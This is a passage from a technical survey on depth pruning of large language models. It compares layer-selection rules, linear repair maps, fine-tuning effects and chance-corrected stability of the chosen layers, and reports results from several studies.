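Chen and colleagues apply this correction after each removal, before scoring the remaining layers. They removed 7 layers from LLaMA-3-8B by block influence and averaged perplexity over three text collections. Average perplexity was 58.4 with one-shot selection, 38.4 with rescoring after each removal, 37.4 with the correction alone, and 27.2 with both. The correction can change which layer is removed next because block influence depends on the length of an update relative to the stream. When the stream is too short, later updates turn it further, so their layers look more important. Hinostroza and colleagues saw the cosine scores of later layers rise after each uncorrected removal.

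In *SHIFT-LLM Distribution Shift Correction in Depth-Pruned LLMs*, Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026) fit a separate correction for each removed layer. The correction predicts the layer's update from its input h as hA + b, where A is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. After compression, the correction needs less than 0.25% of the layer's computation. Corrections for a run of consecutive removed layers combine exactly into one. A single correction of the same kind, fitted to the whole run, would match the run's output on the calibration text at least as well, because it wouldn't have to reproduce the output of each layer in between.

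Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, fit one matrix per gap, but apply it to the whole vector y + m and keep it as an extra step in the model. By construction, no other matrix applied to y + m gives a smaller squared error on the calibration text. The error isn't necessarily smaller than with *ReplaceMe*, which can treat y and m differently. In the example above, y + m is 3 for both tokens, so any map of the sum gives them the same result.

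Yun and colleagues compared these repairs on Llama-3.1-8B after removing the run of consecutive layers whose input and output were most similar. The intact model averages 67.8% on their nine tasks.

| Repair | 7 layers removed | 11 layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| One scale factor | 47.3% | 43.0% |
| Matrix on m | 59.7% | 51.6% |
| Matrix on y + m | 60.0% | 53.9% |

With 7 layers removed, either matrix raises this run above the 57.1% obtained by removing the layers chosen by block influence and making no repair. The comparison doesn't show how the same repair would affect the block influence set.

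Bahri and colleagues did repair several sets, using the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests after they removed a quarter of the layers:

| Layers chosen by | Llama-3.1-8B, unrepaired | Llama-3.1-8B, repaired | Vicuna-7B, unrepaired | Vicuna-7B, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block influence | 57.2% | 61.6% | 55.1% | 55.5% |
| Reverse order, last layer kept | 43.3% | 59.1% | 53.5% | 53.0% |
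| Taylor | 43.3% | 59.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Perplexity | 61.2% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 50.9% |
| Magnitude | 37.8% | 39.4% | 34.9% | 35.1% |

On Llama, repair reduced the spread among the first four rules from 18 points to 3, but it hardly helped the set chosen by magnitude. On Vicuna, repair made the set chosen by perplexity worse, moving it from second place to fourth.

### Repair favours neighbouring layers

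The exhaustive study by Su and colleagues shows how much repair can change the best set. In the half of the study that used repair, they fitted a *ReplaceMe* map for each group of consecutive removed layers. They always kept the first layer, because a group starting there would have no earlier layer to hold the map.

In the invented example of layers A, B and C, repair can change the best pair to remove from A and C to A and B. Suppose A and B are neighbours and C is far away. Without repair, removing A and B does 0.30 of damage and removing A and C does 0.25. With repair, one map can compensate for losing both A and B, including the extra 0.08 of damage from losing them together, and might leave damage of 0.12. Removing A and C takes two maps. Each might leave 0.07 when used alone, but the two together might leave 0.16, because each is fitted with all the other layers present.

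The measurements follow this pattern. At the largest budgets, repair shrank the gap between a set's damage and the sum of its members' separate damages from 57% of the damage to 28% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 62% to 36% on Qwen3-1.7B, and by less on Gemma-3-4B, from 66% to 52%. (The unrepaired figures are higher than those given earlier for the same models, probably because they cover only sets without critical groups.) Separate runs still interact after repair. Summing the damage each repaired run does alone predicts a set's damage well when two groups are missing, but poorly when six are.

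With repair, the best set of four or more groups was a single block or a block plus one short run, whereas without repair it was split into two or three separate runs. The best contiguous block was optimal in 9 of 18 budgets and within 5% of the optimum in 13.

The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text. The cosine rule, which *ReplaceMe* uses, removes the block whose input and output are most similar.

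| Model | Groups removed | Best unrepaired set | Same set, repaired | Best repaired set | Cosine rule, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 73.4 | 50.3 | 41.7 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 76.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 46.7 | 50.6 | 38.3 | 44.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 51.9 | 149.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 33.6 | 26.8 | 22.2 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 35.1 | 94.0 |
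| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 19.1 | 21.3 |

Choosing the best set before repair and then repairing it gives a perplexity 5% to 33% above that of the best repaired set. In two rows, the repair makes the chosen set worse. The cosine rule gives a perplexity 11% to 189% above the optimum. It selects a block of layers, as the optimum does, but often the wrong block.

Su and colleagues tried two ways of fitting later maps on the already repaired model so that separate runs would work together. One raised perplexity by 1% to 16%, and the other lowered it by about 5% on Qwen3-1.7B and made little difference on Llama.

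### Choosing layers on the repaired model

Su and colleagues' main remedy is to include the repair in the greedy search. Before measuring the loss for a candidate layer, the search fits and applies a map for every run of layers that would then be missing. The vectors needed for the maps come from the intact model, so they only have to be collected once. Choosing 12 layers to remove from Llama-3.1-8B took about 12% longer this way than with a greedy search that ignores the repair.

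This search found the exact repaired optimum at every budget on both Qwen3 models, and came within 0.2% of that optimum on Llama and 3.4% on Gemma.

Their other remedy is a score that ranks blocks without running any pruned model. Let δ_t be the error that the repair leaves at token t:

δ_t = y_t + m_t T − z_t

Let g_t be the gradient of the total loss with respect to z_t, the vector that leaves the block in the intact model. The score of the block is

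s = Σ (g_t · δ_t)², summed over all tokens t

The product g_t · δ_t estimates how much the error at token t changes the loss. Squaring it stops increases at some tokens from cancelling decreases at others. An error therefore adds to the score only to the extent that it points in a direction the layers after the block are sensitive to. If g_t is (0.1, 2), an error of (3, 0) adds 0.09 to the score and an error of (0, 1) adds 4, although the first error is three times as long.

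The formula comes from an approximation to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the intact and repaired models. The divergence is lowest when there is no error, so its first-order term vanishes. What remains for small errors is

divergence ≈ ½ × δᵀ F δ

where δ joins the errors at all tokens into one long vector. The matrix F, called the Fisher information, describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to each direction of change. Su and colleagues estimate F from the tokens that actually occur in the text and ignore interactions between errors at different tokens, which gives the sum above.

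Like the Taylor score, this score is reliable only for small changes. But it may work well because it applies the approximation to the error left after repair, which is usually smaller than the whole update of the missing layers. In tests on 22 block lengths across the four models, the block with the lowest score was within 5% of the best block at 19 lengths, compared with 2 for the block chosen by the cosine rule. Ranking blocks by the plain size of the error gave inconsistent results.

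### Results on five models

Su and colleagues then removed single layers instead of pairs and added Qwen3.8-27B, which they had not used while designing the methods. Every model in the table received the same kind of repair, so only the choice of layers differs. Each cell gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, followed by average accuracy on five commonsense and science tests.

| Model | Removed | Cosine rule | Greedy, repaired afterwards | Fisher score | Greedy with repair |
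|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7 of 28 | 53.7, 45.6% | 40.3, 45.9% | 38.7, 44.9% | 37.7, 44.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 28 | 68.7, 40.9% | 59.1, 41.8% | 54.3, 41.1% | 54.3, 41.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 of 34 | 44.7, 50.8% | 50.5, 54.7% | 38.2, 48.1% | 35.9, 50.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13 of 34 | 150.7, 41.5% | 69.1, 44.7% | 97.6, 40.6% | 51.1, 44.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 32 | 40.4, 57.2% | 23.6, 56.2% | 24.3, 51.2% | 22.6, 55.4% |
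| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 94.0, 46.8% | 37.8, 48.4% | 95.9, 39.4% | 34.4, 49.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10 of 40 | 41.9, 51.4% | 27.2, 49.1% | 21.9, 53.0% | 21.9, 54.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15 of 40 | 43.3, 44.5% | 43.1, 43.0% | 34.0, 45.8% | 34.1, 45.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16 of 64 | 28.7, 42.2% | 13.2, 65.7% | 13.4, 66.4% | 13.3, 64.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24 of 64 | 36.9, 42.2% | 17.1, 57.4% | 15.7, 55.5% | 16.0, 57.9% |

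Greedy selection with repair gives a perplexity 20% to 66% lower than the cosine rule does on the four smaller models and about 55% lower on the largest. The cosine rule does especially badly on Qwen3.8-27B because it removes that model's first layers.

Much of this improvement comes from using loss to guide the search, whether or not the search includes the repair. Including the repair in a greedy search lowers perplexity by 4% to 29% on the smaller models, compared with applying it only at the end. On the 27B model, it makes no difference when 16 layers are removed and lowers perplexity by 7% when 24 are removed. Average accuracy on the four smaller models is almost the same, at 48.1% with the repair in the search and 48.0% without it.

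Simpler rules sometimes give better accuracy than greedy selection with repair. With 8 layers removed from Llama, both the cosine rule and block influence (59.5%) do so, despite much higher perplexity. The Fisher score can fail when many layers are removed because it always picks a single block. On Gemma with 13 layers removed, the greedy search chose a block of 8 layers and 5 separate ones, and its perplexity was about half that of the Fisher score's selection.

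Using the repair only during selection is a bad idea. When Su and colleagues deleted the sets of layers chosen by the greedy search with repair but didn't repair the models afterward, perplexity was four times as high on average and nearly 15 times as high in the worst case.

The search improves accuracy more when it optimises the probability of the right answer on training questions from the five tests. It then beats the cosine rule, calculated on the same questions, by 0.9 to 14.1 points on the smaller models and by 24.6 and 17.6 points on the 27B model. Su and colleagues attribute this gain to selecting layers under repair, because both methods had the same data. But the cosine rule doesn't use the right answers, so the objective differs too. A greedy search with the same objective and no repair would separate the two effects. On the 27B model with 16 layers removed, the search with this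 objective reached 66.8% accuracy, hardly more than the Fisher score's 66.4% with Wikipedia text.

### Does fine-tuning make the choice unimportant?

Healing changes the weights of the remaining layers, so it could in principle compensate for worse layer choices than a linear repair can. Hinostroza and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-3-8B models pruned separately for each of their eight benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on its benchmark's training questions, for up to ten passes. The table shows average scores after healing, on a scale where 0 is the score expected from guessing and 100 is perfect. The random results are averages over five draws.

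| Layers removed | Accuracy score | Cosine score | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | 59.6 | about 45 |
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

With a quarter of the layers removed, healing almost closed the gap of about 13 points between the accuracy and cosine scores. Hinostroza and colleagues' results for the individual tests don't support their description of random removal as competitive at this budget. Random removal averaged about 45 across those tests, 15 points behind the other two methods. It came fairly close on PIQA, with 78.7% against 84.2% for the accuracy score, but reached only 34.6% on MMLU, against 61.6%.

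With half the layers removed, the choice of layers clearly mattered even after healing. The healed model pruned by accuracy scores averaged 11 points higher than the one pruned by cosine scores. Nearly half of that gap came from MMLU, where the accuracy-pruned model answered 55.5% of the questions correctly and the cosine-pruned model answered 26.1%.

This kind of healing restores lost ability, but it also trains the model for the test. With a quarter of their layers removed, the healed models pruned by the accuracy and cosine scores beat the intact model, which had no such training and would get about 55 on the same scale. Hinostroza and colleagues also picked the best of the ten passes by its test score, which somewhat inflates every method's result.

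Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on general instructions instead, and random removal did much worse. With a quarter of the layers removed, random removal averaged 29% to 31% on three of their four models, while removing the deepest layers averaged 49% to 53%. On Gemma2-2B the gap was only 4 points. Luck probably explains some of this variation, because a random choice of 8 layers out of 32 includes layer 1 or layer 2 about 44% of the time, and those are often the layers whose removal does the most damage.

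The fine-tuning method also affects the comparison. Lu and colleagues tried training only the output head and the last three remaining layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model pruned of its deepest layers then averaged 58.1%, and the one pruned by Taylor score averaged 57.0%, a gap of 1.1 points compared with 4.7 under LoRA. The Taylor-pruned model's MMLU accuracy rose from 28.6% to 62.8%. The model is unlikely to have learned that many facts from general instructions, so most of the knowledge must have survived the pruning, and LoRA must have failed to make it usable.

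The choice of fine-tuning text can affect accuracy more than the choice between reasonable sets of layers to remove. With the same 8 layers removed, average accuracy was 59.8% after fine-tuning on Dolly, a collection of human-written instructions, and 41.7% after fine-tuning on MMLU questions.

Choosing layers on the retrained model did not clearly help in experiments by Lu and colleagues, who removed one layer at a time and fine-tuned the model before scoring the next. For the Taylor score, this raised accuracy by less than one percentage point under LoRA. When they trained only the head and the last layers, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 37.5%. They suspect that the repeated training made the model lose earlier knowledge.

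A linear repair can recover nearly as much accuracy as a short fine-tuning run. After Bahri and colleagues removed deep layers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its accuracy on multiple-choice tests was 43.3%. Their linear repair raised it to 59.1%, LoRA training on 10,000 web passages raised it to 60.0%, and both together raised it to 61.1%. Long reasoning is harder to restore.

Su and colleagues fine-tuned their repaired models for 200 LoRA steps on web text, with three random seeds. The greedy sets still had lower perplexity on web text than the cosine sets in 7 of 8 comparisons, but the gaps were smaller. On Wikipedia text, for instance, the greedy set's advantage on Llama with 8 layers removed fell from 44% to 27%.

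The greedy sets were more accurate in only 5 of the 8 comparisons. On Llama with 8 layers removed, the cosine set's lead grew from 1.8 points before healing to 4.1 after it. With 12 removed, the greedy set was 2.2 points ahead before healing and 1.8 points behind after it. Results differed by at most half a point between seeds, so random variation in training doesn't explain the reversal. An engineer who plans to fine-tune should therefore compare a few candidate sets after a short training run.

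## When two runs pick different layers, is it noise or a real difference?

When the same selection method returns two different removal sets, either the layers' scores were close and the limited sample of calibration text decided between them by chance, or the method tends to select different layers for the two texts. In both cases, the engineer also needs to know whether the two pruned models perform differently.

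### A near tie at the cut-off

Suppose a method has to remove eight layers. Seven choices are clear, and the eighth is either layer X or layer Y. Measured on unlimited text, removing X would raise the loss by 0.04 and removing Y would raise it by 0.05, so X is the right choice. But the run uses a limited sample, and its estimate of the difference between those two increases has a standard error of 0.01, as large as the true difference.

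If the errors follow a normal distribution, the run picks Y by mistake with probability

P(mistake) = Φ(−0.01 / 0.01) = Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16

where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. Two independent runs disagree when exactly one of them makes the mistake, which has a probability of 2 × 0.16 × 0.84, or about 0.27. Four times as much text halves the standard error to 0.005. The chance of a mistake then falls to about 2%, and the chance of disagreement to about 4%.

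Now suppose that text from another domain reverses the true order, so that removing Y raises the loss by 0.04 and removing X raises it by 0.05. More text from the first domain doesn't help, because it only makes the run more likely to choose X, which is the wrong layer for the second domain. The table shows how often two runs disagree:

| Source of the two samples | Original amount of text | Four times as much |
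|---|---|---|
| Same domain | 27% | 4% |
| Different domains | 73% | 96% |

When layers are scored on more text, runs on the same domain pick the same layers more often, and runs on different domains do so less often. A single pair of removal sets can't show whether a difference is noise or real. If two sets of eight layers differ by one layer, their overlap is 0.78 (seven shared layers out of nine distinct ones), whatever the cause.

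Su and colleagues measured every subset, so they could study sampling noise separately from any effect of the search. With 16 calibration sequences from Wikipedia, the best set on the calibration text was also the best on separate test text in 13 of 17 settings. They attribute the other four to sampling noise. When they drew samples of increasing size from a pool of 64 sequences, agreement rose to 100% at 64 on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B. The rise supports their explanation, but the 100% may be guaranteed, because a sample of all 64 sequences is the whole pool and would have to give the same best set.

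### Many sets with nearly the same loss

Noise mostly swaps layers whose scores are close. If the score is a good measure of damage, such a swap adds little damage. Choosing Y instead of X in the example adds 0.01 to the loss, which raises perplexity by 1%.

When several layers are nearly tied, runs can choose very different sets with similar losses. Suppose that removing any one of 12 layers raises the loss by 0.10 to 0.12, and that these increases add up when several layers are removed. There are 495 ways to remove 8 of the 12. Any two of these sets share at least four layers, so their losses differ by at most 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, and their perplexities by at most about 8%. Yet two random sets share only 5.3 layers on average, an overlap of about 0.5.

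Jansen and colleagues ranked many such candidates by their energy in a binary optimisation, lowest first. When they removed 16 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, the leading sets were similar and consisted mostly of layers from the second half of the model. The first set to include an early layer was 17 places below the top. It removed layers 2 and 25 instead of layers 14 and 17 but otherwise matched the top set, giving an overlap of 0.78. After retraining, it beat the top set on all six benchmarks, by 6.7 points on GSM8K and by 0.8 to 2.5 points on the other five.

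A clearer case of near-equivalence comes from removing 8 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. The lowest-energy set and the block influence set share only four layers, an overlap of 0.33. These are the scores without retraining:

| Test | Intact model | Lowest energy | Block influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 82.2% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 66.6% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
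| Winogrande (common sense) | 82.8% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 60.6% | 58.6% | 59.1% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 69.8% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.7% | 82.6% | 90.1% |

The two pruned models score within half a point of each other on five of the six tests, but they differ by 7.5 points on GSM8K. Both also beat the unpruned model on GSM8K, so those scores may partly reflect how the models format their answers.

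These sets overlap far less than the same two methods' 40-layer sets, which had an overlap of 0.82 but gave MMLU scores 23 points apart.

*Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) also reports that pruning different layers gives comparable results. At each layer, its method connects every prompt to the prompts with the most similar vectors, then tracks how long the loops in the resulting network persist from layer to layer. It removes the layers where this persistence is within 10% of its peak. The paper compares this method with block influence and angular distance, which chose the same layers as each other when removing the same number.

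Gardinazzi and colleagues describe their method as "often selecting different layers", but the sets are very similar. In each cell with two scores, the first is for the topological method and the second for the similarity methods:

| Model | Topological | Similarity | Overlap | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20–27 | 21–28 | 0.78 | 37.4%, 44.0% | 44.7%, 42.8% | 68.7%, 67.7% |
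| Llama 3 8B | 20–28 | 20–28 | 1.00 | 53.4% | 41.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20–29 | 19–28 | 0.82 | 53.2%, 38.2% | 36.7%, 34.5% | 66.5%, 63.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 19–29 | 18–28 | 0.83 | not tested | 31.4%, 35.0% | 55.7%, 58.1% |

The sets are identical on Llama 3. On the other three models, one set is the other shifted by a single layer. The scores are comparable on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where they differ by 1 to 3.5 points, but not on MMLU.

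### When one swapped layer matters

The two sets for Mistral differ only in that one removes layer 29 and the other removes layer 19. Removing layer 19 lowered accuracy from 53.2% to 38.2% on MMLU and from 62.3% to 30.6% on Commonsense-QA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The choice hardly affected results on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, so checking only those two tests would have missed the difference.

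On Llama 2, removing layer 20 instead of layer 28 lowered the Commonsense-QA score by 14 points but raised the score on WSC, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, by 9 points. Most of this difference doesn't show in the average over the six tests that Gardinazzi and colleagues ran, where the two pruned versions score 50.4% and 52.2%. In both models, keeping the earlier layer kept accuracy higher on MMLU and Commonsense-QA, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

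A 20-point change on one test also changes a six-test average by 3.3 points. Jansen and colleagues report a similar case for Nemotron-3-Nano, from which they removed two mixture-of-experts layers. Each of these layers contains many small feed-forward networks and sends each token to only a few of them. The model scored 85% on AIME25, a mathematics competition, with layers 8 and 45 removed, and 65% with layers 38 and 45 removed. The six-test averages were 66.2% and 63.2%. Without AIME25, they would have been 62.4% and 62.8%, and removing layers 38 and 45 would have ranked higher.

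AIME25 has only 30 problems, so a 20-point gap is six problems. Jansen and colleagues ran each problem 10 times and found standard errors of 1 to 2 points for most of the pruned models. In another evaluation with different sampling settings, the gap was 25 points. Random variation in the answers therefore doesn't explain the gap, although repeating the same 30 problems can't show how large it would be on others.

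Two sets can also have similar average scores but differ much more on individual tasks. When Su and colleagues removed 8 layers from Llama-3.1-8B and repaired the model, the set chosen by their greedy search averaged 55.4% and the set chosen by the cosine rule averaged 57.2%. On WinoGrande, the greedy set scored 54.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the cosine set scored 69.7%. The greedy set did better on PIQA, with 73.5% against 68.2%.

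A difference caused by noise can therefore still affect what the pruned model can do. If two layers are nearly tied on perplexity but only one matters for a particular task, a new sample of text can change whether the pruned model keeps that ability. In Llama-3.1-8B, exchanging layers 29 and 30 changed BoolQ scores, which shows how narrow such an effect can be. More calibration text makes the choice steadier, but the chosen layer may still be the wrong one to remove for the task. Preventing that requires changing the objective or testing on the task itself.

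### Correcting agreement for chance

Statisticians face the same problem in feature selection, where they choose which variables a model should use. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) defines stability as how little the chosen set changes when the data are sampled again. None of the 15 existing measures it examines has all five properties it requires. Jaccard overlap, one of the 15, lacks only correction for chance.

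Their own measure can be applied directly to layers. Suppose M runs each choose from d candidate layers. Let p_f be the fraction of runs that remove layer f, and let k be the average number of layers removed. Then

stability = 1 − [ (1/d) × Σ s_f² ] / [ (k/d) × (1 − k/d) ]

where s_f² = M/(M − 1) × p_f × (1 − p_f), and the sum covers all d layers. The term s_f² is zero when every run treats layer f the same way and largest when the runs are evenly split. The denominator is the average value of s_f² that random selection would produce. A stability of 1 means that all runs chose the same set, and random selection gives 0 on average.

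If every run removes exactly k layers, the formula is equivalent to

stability = (average number shared by two runs − k²/d) / (k − k²/d)

where k²/d is the number that two random sets would share on average.

Suppose five runs each remove 8 of 32 layers. All five remove the same seven layers, but three runs remove layer 20 as the eighth and two remove layer 26. Those two layers each have s_f² = 5/4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.3, and every other layer has s_f² = 0. The stability is 1 − (0.6/32) / (0.25 × 0.75) = 0.9, which is excellent on the conventional scale adopted by Nogueira and colleagues, where values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent.

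Correcting for chance can change a comparison. In the repeated draws by Zuo and colleagues, the average overlap was 0.74 for LLaMA-7B and 0.65 for Qwen-3B. More of LLaMA's overlap comes from chance, because they chose 16 of its 32 layers and only 10 of Qwen's 36. Correcting the averages for chance gives a stability of about 0.7 for both models.

Stability also depends on which layers count as candidates. The five block influence sets that Lu and colleagues obtained with different numbers of passages have a stability of 0.43 if all 32 layers are candidates, but only about 0.01 if the candidates are the 14 layers that appear in at least one set. An engineer who protects certain layers from removal should therefore not count them in d.

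Nogueira and colleagues also give a standard error. For a fixed number of removed layers, it simplifies to

standard error = (2/M) × √( Σ (a_i − ā)² ) / (k − k²/d)

where a_i is the sum of p_f over the layers that run i removes, and ā is the average of a_i over the runs. In the example with five runs, this gives 0.015, or a 95% interval of about 0.87 to 0.93. The formula comes from a large-sample approximation, so it is rough for five runs. It also gives zero when all runs agree, although another run could still differ.

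A single stability figure doesn't show which layers are in doubt, so it is worth also reporting the selection frequencies p_f. Kim, Yun and colleagues instead divide the number of layers that all seven of their searches removed by the number that at least one search removed. When each search removed 7 layers from LLaMA3.1 8B, this ratio was 4/10 under perplexity and 1/14 under the margin objective. Adding runs can only lower the ratio or leave it unchanged, so it isn't comparable between studies with different numbers of runs.

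The stability measure also treats every swap alike. Replacing layer 20 with layer 21 counts as much as replacing it with layer 3, even if layers 20 and 21 do similar work. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses the corresponding problem for correlated variables.

### How to tell noise from a real difference

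To test whether a change of corpus really changes the best layers to remove, an engineer can combine repeated draws with tests of the pruned models:

1. Draw at least five separate samples from each corpus, with the same number of passages and the same passage length. Keep the model, budget, objective, search and repair fixed.
2. Select a removal set on each sample, and record how often each layer is chosen.
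3. Calculate the chance-corrected agreement between sets from the same corpus, and between sets from different corpora. The formula based on the number of shared layers works for both.
4. Repeat the selection with four times as much text.
5. Test every distinct set on the same held-out tasks, and report each task separately.

If runs on the same corpus agree little about which layers to prune, and runs on different corpora agree no less, there is no evidence that the corpus matters, and the differences are probably noise. If runs on the same corpus agree closely but runs on different corpora agree little, the corpus probably matters. More text should then widen the gap, as in the example of layers X and Y.

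A permutation test can check whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. With five sets from each of two corpora, there are 126 ways to divide the ten sets into two groups of five. If the choice of corpus made no difference, the true division would have a 1 in 126 chance of giving the largest gap.

Held-out tests then show whether the choice of layers affects the pruned model's quality. A difference in scores between corpora should be large compared with the variation among layer sets chosen using different samples of the same corpus. The tests also have sampling error. At 60% accuracy, a 1,000-question test has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a 1-point difference means little.

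A comparison by Jansen and colleagues comes close to the last step. They selected 12 of the 40 layers in Qwen3-14B using three datasets, with 2,048 samples from each. For two datasets, they also tested the set that came second in the ranking:

| Calibration text | MMLU, top set | MMLU, second set | HellaSwag, top set | HellaSwag, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-2.5 (instructions) | 71.8% | not tested | 34.7% | not tested |
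| LMSYS-Chat-1M (chatbot conversations) | 63.0% | 60.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| WikiText-2 (encyclopedia articles) | 27.1% | 31.9% | 32.4% | 36.3% |

On MMLU, the top two sets from the same dataset differ by 2 to 5 points, while every set chosen on conversations or instructions beats every set chosen on WikiText-2 by at least 28 points. This suggests that the choice of dataset made a real difference. HellaSwag accuracy shows no such pattern. Repeating the selection on new samples from the same dataset would measure noise better, since it wouldn't necessarily produce the second-ranked set.

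Repeating the selection doesn't have to take long. A one-shot score such as block influence is an average over tokens, so the engineer can store each passage's contribution and recalculate the ranking for thousands of resampled collections without running the model again. Greedy selection needs a new search for each sample, but at the speed Su and colleagues reported for removing 12 layers from Llama-3.1-8B, ten searches would take a little over an hour on one GPU. Resampling can't show the effect of kinds of text that the original collection lacks.

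Even so, few pruning papers report repeated draws of calibration text. Of the layer-removal studies described so far, only Ma and colleagues, Pandhare and Dhoka, and Su and colleagues (with their pool of 64 sequences) clearly do. Others change the type or amount of text instead. For example, *PDTrim* (2025) reports that its choice of layers in LLaMA3.1-8B is stable across several calibration sets and sizes, but it removes only 3 or 5 of the 32 layers.

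Running a method with several random seeds doesn't always show how much its results depend on the calibration text. *PALS* (2026), which decides how many weights to set to zero in each layer, reports nine runs that all use the same calibration set and differ only in how they break ties. The paper acknowledges that it did not formally test sensitivity to the calibration text, and argues that the noise should be small because each layer's statistics come from about 262,000 tokens. But those tokens come from only 128 passages, and tokens from the same passage aren't independent.

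*OPTIMA* (2025) tests a method for adjusting the remaining weights after others have been set to zero. Over five draws of 128 web passages, the method's average accuracy on six tasks had a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, compared with a gain of 1.39 points over the baseline. The paper also uses that standard deviation to judge its other results, and notes that its smallest gains are about the same size as the noise.

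## What do removable layers say about redundancy?

Repeated runs can agree that a layer is safe to remove without showing why. Researchers usually call such a layer redundant, but the word can mean three different things:

- Inactive: the layer's update makes almost no difference to the output, whatever the input.
- Replaceable: the layer does useful work, but other layers do enough of the same work to cover for it.
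- Unneeded for the test: no other layer does this work, but the test doesn't require it.

If a model loses a layer and still passes a test, any of these could be the reason. Two further experiments help to tell them apart. One removes the layer together with another that might cover for it, and the other uses a different test. For a layer A and a possible stand-in B, the expected results are:

| Layer A is | Remove A, same test | Remove A and B, same test | Remove A, different test |
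|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | No damage | Same damage as removing B | No damage |
| Replaceable by B | No damage | More damage than removing B | No damage |
| Unneeded for the test | No damage | Same damage as removing B | Damage |

Real layers can be mixtures. A layer might be replaceable for predicting ordinary prose and essential for long calculations.

### Flat accuracy, rising loss

Much of the interest in removable layers goes back to two papers from 2024. In one, Gromov and colleagues removed longer and longer blocks of consecutive layers from seven models, briefly fine-tuning each pruned model on web pages to repair the damage. Accuracy on MMLU stayed close to its original level up to a threshold, then dropped to the 25% expected from guessing. The threshold was about 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

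The healed models' loss on web pages rose slowly and steadily as layers were removed, with no jump at the threshold. The layers removed before the threshold had therefore helped to predict text, even though MMLU scores did not change when they were removed.

Multiple-choice accuracy can stay the same while a model gradually gets worse. Suppose the right option leads the next best by 1.0 in log-probability, and each removed layer reduces that lead by 0.1. The model still answers correctly after nine removals but gets the question wrong after eleven. This doesn't fully explain why the real drop in accuracy was so sharp, because the lead varies between questions, which should make the drop more gradual.

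The other 2024 paper, by Men and colleagues, contains an even clearer case. They removed layers with low block influence from a copy of Llama-2-7B whose weights they stored at reduced precision:

| Layers removed, of 32 | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 43.2% |
| 4 | 10.2 | 41.6% |
| 8 | 22.3 | 41.7% |
| 9 | 40.8 | 43.4% |

Perplexity rose fivefold while MMLU accuracy ended where it began. These nine layers were plainly active, but MMLU didn't need what they did.

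Gromov and colleagues suggested that their results mean either that training fails to make proper use of the deeper layers or that the shallower layers hold most of the knowledge that MMLU tests. They then ran other tests on pruned versions of Llama-2-70B to find out what the deeper layers might do. Accuracy on HellaSwag and on GSM8K's school mathematics fell as soon as they removed any layers. Accuracy on MMLU stayed flat at first, even when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering. They took this as initial evidence that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for knowledge.

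The HellaSwag result only weakly supports this, because Hinostroza and colleagues later preserved most of LLaMA-3-8B's HellaSwag accuracy by choosing the layers differently. The version of MMLU with written reasoning is also a less sensitive test, because the intact model had less accuracy to lose. It scored only about 43%, compared with 69% when it answered directly.

Repair is further evidence that many removable layers are active. Shopkhoev and colleagues replaced the removed layers with a single fitted matrix, which restored much of the lost quality. If those layers had been inactive, removing them would not have reduced quality in the first place. The layers' computation mattered a great deal, but much of it was simple enough for a linear map to approximate.

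### The curse of depth

Even if few layers are completely inactive, deep layers could still do less than they should, and one explanation is how models normalise the residual stream. Most current language models use pre-norm, in which each attention or feed-forward part normalises a copy of the stream, computes an update from the copy, and adds the update to the original stream. The older post-norm design normalises the stream itself after every addition, which stops it from growing.

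Wenfang Sun and others named the problem the curse of depth in a 2025 paper. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the explanation, the variance of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth in pre-norm models, which pushes deep layers towards passing their input through unchanged.

Normalisation could explain this. It divides the stream vector by a measure of its size, so a change of length 1 becomes a change of about 0.1 in the normalised copy if the stream has length 10, and about 0.01 if it has length 100. In the second case, the layer's update hardly responds to the change, but the stream still carries the full change to the next layer.

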